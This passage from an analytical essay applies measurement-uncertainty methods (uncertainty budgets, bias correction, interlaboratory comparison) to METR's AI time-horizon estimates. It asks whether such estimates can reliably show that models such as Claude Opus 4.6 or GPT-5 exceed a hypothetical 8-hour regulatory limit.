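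The drop on private tasks comes from the choice of tasks, so the published interval already allows for it. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, which caused most of the drop, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

METR concludes that reasonable choices of analysis generally keep an estimate inside its published interval, and that the selection of tasks matters more than any of these choices. The table supports the first conclusion, since every figure lies within the Opus 4.6 interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last only just does. That is reassuring for METR's main purpose, which is to track progress across several orders of magnitude, but less so at a legal limit. The interval contains 8 hours, so an alternative analysis can stay well inside it and still reverse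 the verdict. Under simple acceptance, the model fails on the first two rows and passes on the other five.

### A sample budget

This budget lists standard uncertainties in the natural log of the horizon for a model near the top of METR's range. The choice of tasks contributes 0.35, the value that METR's better intervals imply. The curve contributes ln(1.5)/√12 = 0.12, assuming that all values in a range whose top is 1.5 times its bottom are equally likely on the log scale. Because of noise in the task lengths, the true horizon could be anywhere from 40% to 100% of the published one, and the same assumption over that range gives ln(1/0.4)/√12 = 0.26.

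| Component | Type of evaluation | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | A (bootstrap) | 0.35 |
| Choice of curve | B (range of alternatives) | 0.12 |
| Noise in task lengths | B (METR's range) | 0.26 |
| Combined | | 0.45 |

With u = 0.45, the acceptance limit for 95% assurance falls from 4.5 hours to about 3.8. GPT-5, at 3.6 hours, would still pass, and Claude Opus 4.5 would still fail. A regulator could be 95% sure of a breach only if the measured time horizon were at least 16.8 hours, up from 14.2. METR distrusts its measurements above 16 hours, so the regulator couldn't prove a breach of an 8-hour limit to that standard with these tasks.

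The errors aren't quite independent. METR found that the different curves gave much closer answers after it adjusted for noise, with a spread of about 1.15 among the three noise-adjusted figures for the full set of tasks in the table. Using that spread would cut the curve component to 0.04 but barely change the total, which would be 0.44. The length component is more doubtful. METR found that noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so 0.26 is probably too large for a model measured around 4 hours. Leaving out the length component gives u = 0.37 and an acceptance limit of about 4.4 hours.

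For strong models, the uncertainty budget weakens the case for buying more tasks. Tripling the number of task families would cut the sampling component to 0.20, but if the other components stayed the same, the total would fall only to 0.35, which a regulator might have thought it was already. Timing people on the existing long tasks would reduce a different component. Of the tasks that take 8 hours or more, 26 still lack human times. Four attempts at each would take more than 800 hours of skilled work, and some attempts would fail.

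### Correcting for bias

The sample budget treats a probable bias as random, but under the GUM the evaluator would also correct the estimate. For Opus 4.6, correcting the estimate changes the result much more than widening the interval. With the published interval, the chance that the model's true horizon is 8 hours or less is 17%. Adding the other two components to u raises that only to 21%, while moving the estimate to the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes raises it to about 50%.

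METR hasn't adopted the noise-adjusted figures as its official estimates, and it has good reasons for caution. When it added as much noise as it believes the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase. Whether SIMEX is suitable also depends on the kind of error. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, distinguishes recorded task lengths that scatter around the true ones from true lengths that scatter around the recorded ones, as they might if experts assigned tasks to rough categories. Adding noise raises the SIMEX curve in both cases, but in the second the extrapolation corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. In Zhao's example, which concerns a different statistic, the over-correction was 5.5% to 9.9%.

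In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study of AI on labour-market tasks, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test whether errors in task durations could have flattened a slope of −1.08 to the −0.27 they measured. This would have required a typical error of a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausibly large. METR's noise estimates imply a typical error of a factor of about 1.7 for a single human attempt and 2 for an expert guess. Errors of that size could plausibly flatten METR's curves moderately, but not extremely.

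Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, is a possible correction in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that counting them raises horizons by 28–47%. If this effect and a 30% reduction for noise multiplied, they would roughly cancel. A regulator that applied only its preferred correction could move the strongest models to either side of the limit.

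ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%. Starting from 0.35, that is equivalent to adding a component of 0.19, somewhat less than the 0.26 in the sample budget. A shared error would matter far more. If all the recorded times were off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Treating that factor as one standard uncertainty would raise u to 0.95 and lower the acceptance limit to 1.7 hours. This case is extreme because it assumes that averaging over people cancels none of the error. However, most of the longest tasks rely on expert guesses, and experts could easily share a bias.

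Zhao's main results show how much a conclusion can depend on the source of the task times. He used repeated attempts at the same task to study whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Across all of METR's newer tasks, nine of the ten strongest models showed signs of a rising risk of failure. None did when he kept only the tasks that people had timed. He could not determine whether errors in the times or a different mix of tasks caused the change.

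### Other people's curves

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026), an analysis from outside METR, also refitted METR's data, using isotonic regression instead of a logistic curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer, and it produces a descending staircase instead of a smooth S. Across 18 models, its Brier score on held-out results was about 8% better than the logistic's. It put Opus 4.5 at 3.7 hours, compared with METR's 5.3, and GPT-5 at 1.8 hours, compared with METR's 3.6. The GPT-5 figure is slightly below METR's 95% interval, which starts at 2.0 hours.

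A staircase depends heavily on the few tasks near its 50% step, so its estimates jump when those tasks change. Gulyas smoothed the estimates by taking medians over many resampled fits. He also replaced the ordinary bootstrap, which gives unreliable intervals for this method, with one that draws smaller samples.

The logistic curve avoids such jumps by drawing on tasks far from the 50% point, but this can distort the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of the six tasks then in the two-to-four-hour range. The fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. A reader of the post described estimating horizons with local linear regression, which fits a separate line around each task length and uses mainly nearby tasks. The intervals were a bit wider and the trend was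 similar. METR's intervals are thus narrower partly because METR assumes a logistic shape.

Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve nearly coincided with the logistic curve for the strongest models. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of its estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Their result therefore supports METR's estimates for an 8-hour limit.

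*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". It treats the fitted horizons as summaries of one benchmark and as dependent on the human baseline and the mix of attempts.

The disagreement is much wider at 80% success. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian model from educational testing, in which tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. The horizon at 80% success on a randomly chosen task was roughly ten times shorter than METR's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 0.8 minutes, against METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest models. He suspected the difference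 arose because Moss had mixed guessed task lengths with measured ones when estimating how much difficulty varies. Moss thinks his own intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact.

Two reasonable models of overlapping data give 80% time horizons that differ by a factor of about 20, while the alternatives at 50% mostly differ by a factor of less than 2. A legislature might prefer an 80% limit because it seems closer to reliable work, but that limit would need a much larger uncertainty u.

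Doubling times vary far less with the choice of analysis than individual horizons do, but that doesn't help a regulator with a fixed limit. ErnestScribbler's doubling times varied by under 10% across every version of the analysis, and Gulyas obtained between 111 and 130 days whichever curve and success rate he used.

### Beyond the longest tasks

If a fitted curve crosses 50% within the range of tasks METR has tested, the horizon is an interpolation, with data on both sides. If it crosses beyond the 30-hour ceiling of Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon is an extrapolation that depends on the curve's assumed shape. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight-line relation between human time and AI difficulty may not continue past the existing tasks, and a check that assumes a straight line wouldn't detect a bend.

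Metrologists avoid this problem by using an instrument only within its calibrated range. A chemist whose sample reads above the strongest reference solution usually dilutes the sample and measures again, or reports only that the concentration is above the top of the range. A laboratory that needs higher readings first obtains references for the higher range. METR likewise reported only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, "at least 16 hours". That is enough for the model to fail an 8-hour limit under simple acceptance, but it gives no reliable upper bound.

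An AI model has no exact equivalent of dilution. The closest may be to measure at a higher success rate, where the horizon is shorter and lies among tasks METR already has. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, far below the 30-hour ceiling. This would avoid extrapolation, but Moss's dispute with the statistician shows that analysts disagree even more about horizons at higher success rates.

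A better solution for a fixed limit is to test the model at the limit. A horizon exceeds 8 hours exactly when the success rate at 8 hours exceeds 50%, so the evaluator could concentrate on tasks of about that length. With 31 unrelated 8-hour tasks, the regulator could be 95% sure that a model's success rate was below half only if it solved 10 or fewer. The easy tasks and the 30-hour ceiling would then not affect the verdict. The lengths of the 8-hour tasks would matter more, however, so people would have to time them.

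The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update raised the ceiling on the time horizons the suite can measure. If most of those tasks' lengths are guesses, the update reduced the extrapolation problem but increased the task-length component of the uncertainty budget.

### Comparing one evaluator with another

A laboratory can overlook a component of its own budget, so metrologists also check budgets from outside. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same item, or samples of the same material, without seeing one another's results. If their results differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one budget is too small. A common score for two laboratories is

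E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ their expanded uncertainties. A score above 1 suggests that the stated uncertainties don't explain the difference. For time horizons, the results and uncertainties would be in log units.

No two evaluators appear to have published independent measurements of the same model's horizon on the same tasks. The reanalyses by Gulyas, Moss, Zhao and the others reuse METR's attempts, so they check its calculations but not its measurements. The companies' in-house figures that Naam cites describe different work, so a difference from METR's figures doesn't show that either is wrong.

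The closest evidence comes from METR's comparisons of its own measurements. METR ran five models on its original tasks in both its old and new agent software. With the new software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. In task-by-task comparisons, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. On the newer tasks, the differences for three models imply a standard uncertainty of only about 0.08 from software and chance together. Adding that to the sample budget would raise u from 0.45 to 0.46.

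METR's change of tasks in January 2026 is a harder test. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, which gives E = 0.4, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which gives E = 0.8. Both scores would be satisfactory if the measurements were independent, as the formula assumes, but Zhao counts 155 tasks that appear in both collections. If tasks were unrelated and equally weighted, this overlap would more than halve the difference expected from sampling alone, and the scores would become about 0.9 for GPT-5 and 1.7 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is therefore hard to explain by chance, and METR's new estimate is below its old interval, which started at 4.0 minutes.

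METR thinks the likely explanation is that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it updated the collection without rigid selection criteria. The bootstrap can't include this effect, because it redraws only from the tasks METR already has. Another organisation that wrote its own software tasks from the same general description might get estimates that differ from METR's by more.

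A proper comparison would need two stages. Evaluators would first run the same models on the same private tasks, which they would agree to keep secret. This would check their software, scoring and detection of cheating. Each evaluator would then write and time a new collection of tasks from a common written description and measure the same models again. Only the second stage would test the component of 0.35, and it would cost far more, since each evaluator would have to pay people to complete long tasks. The evaluators would also need continued access to the same versions of the models. When METR changed its collection, it couldn't re-measure some older models because their developers had already withdrawn them.
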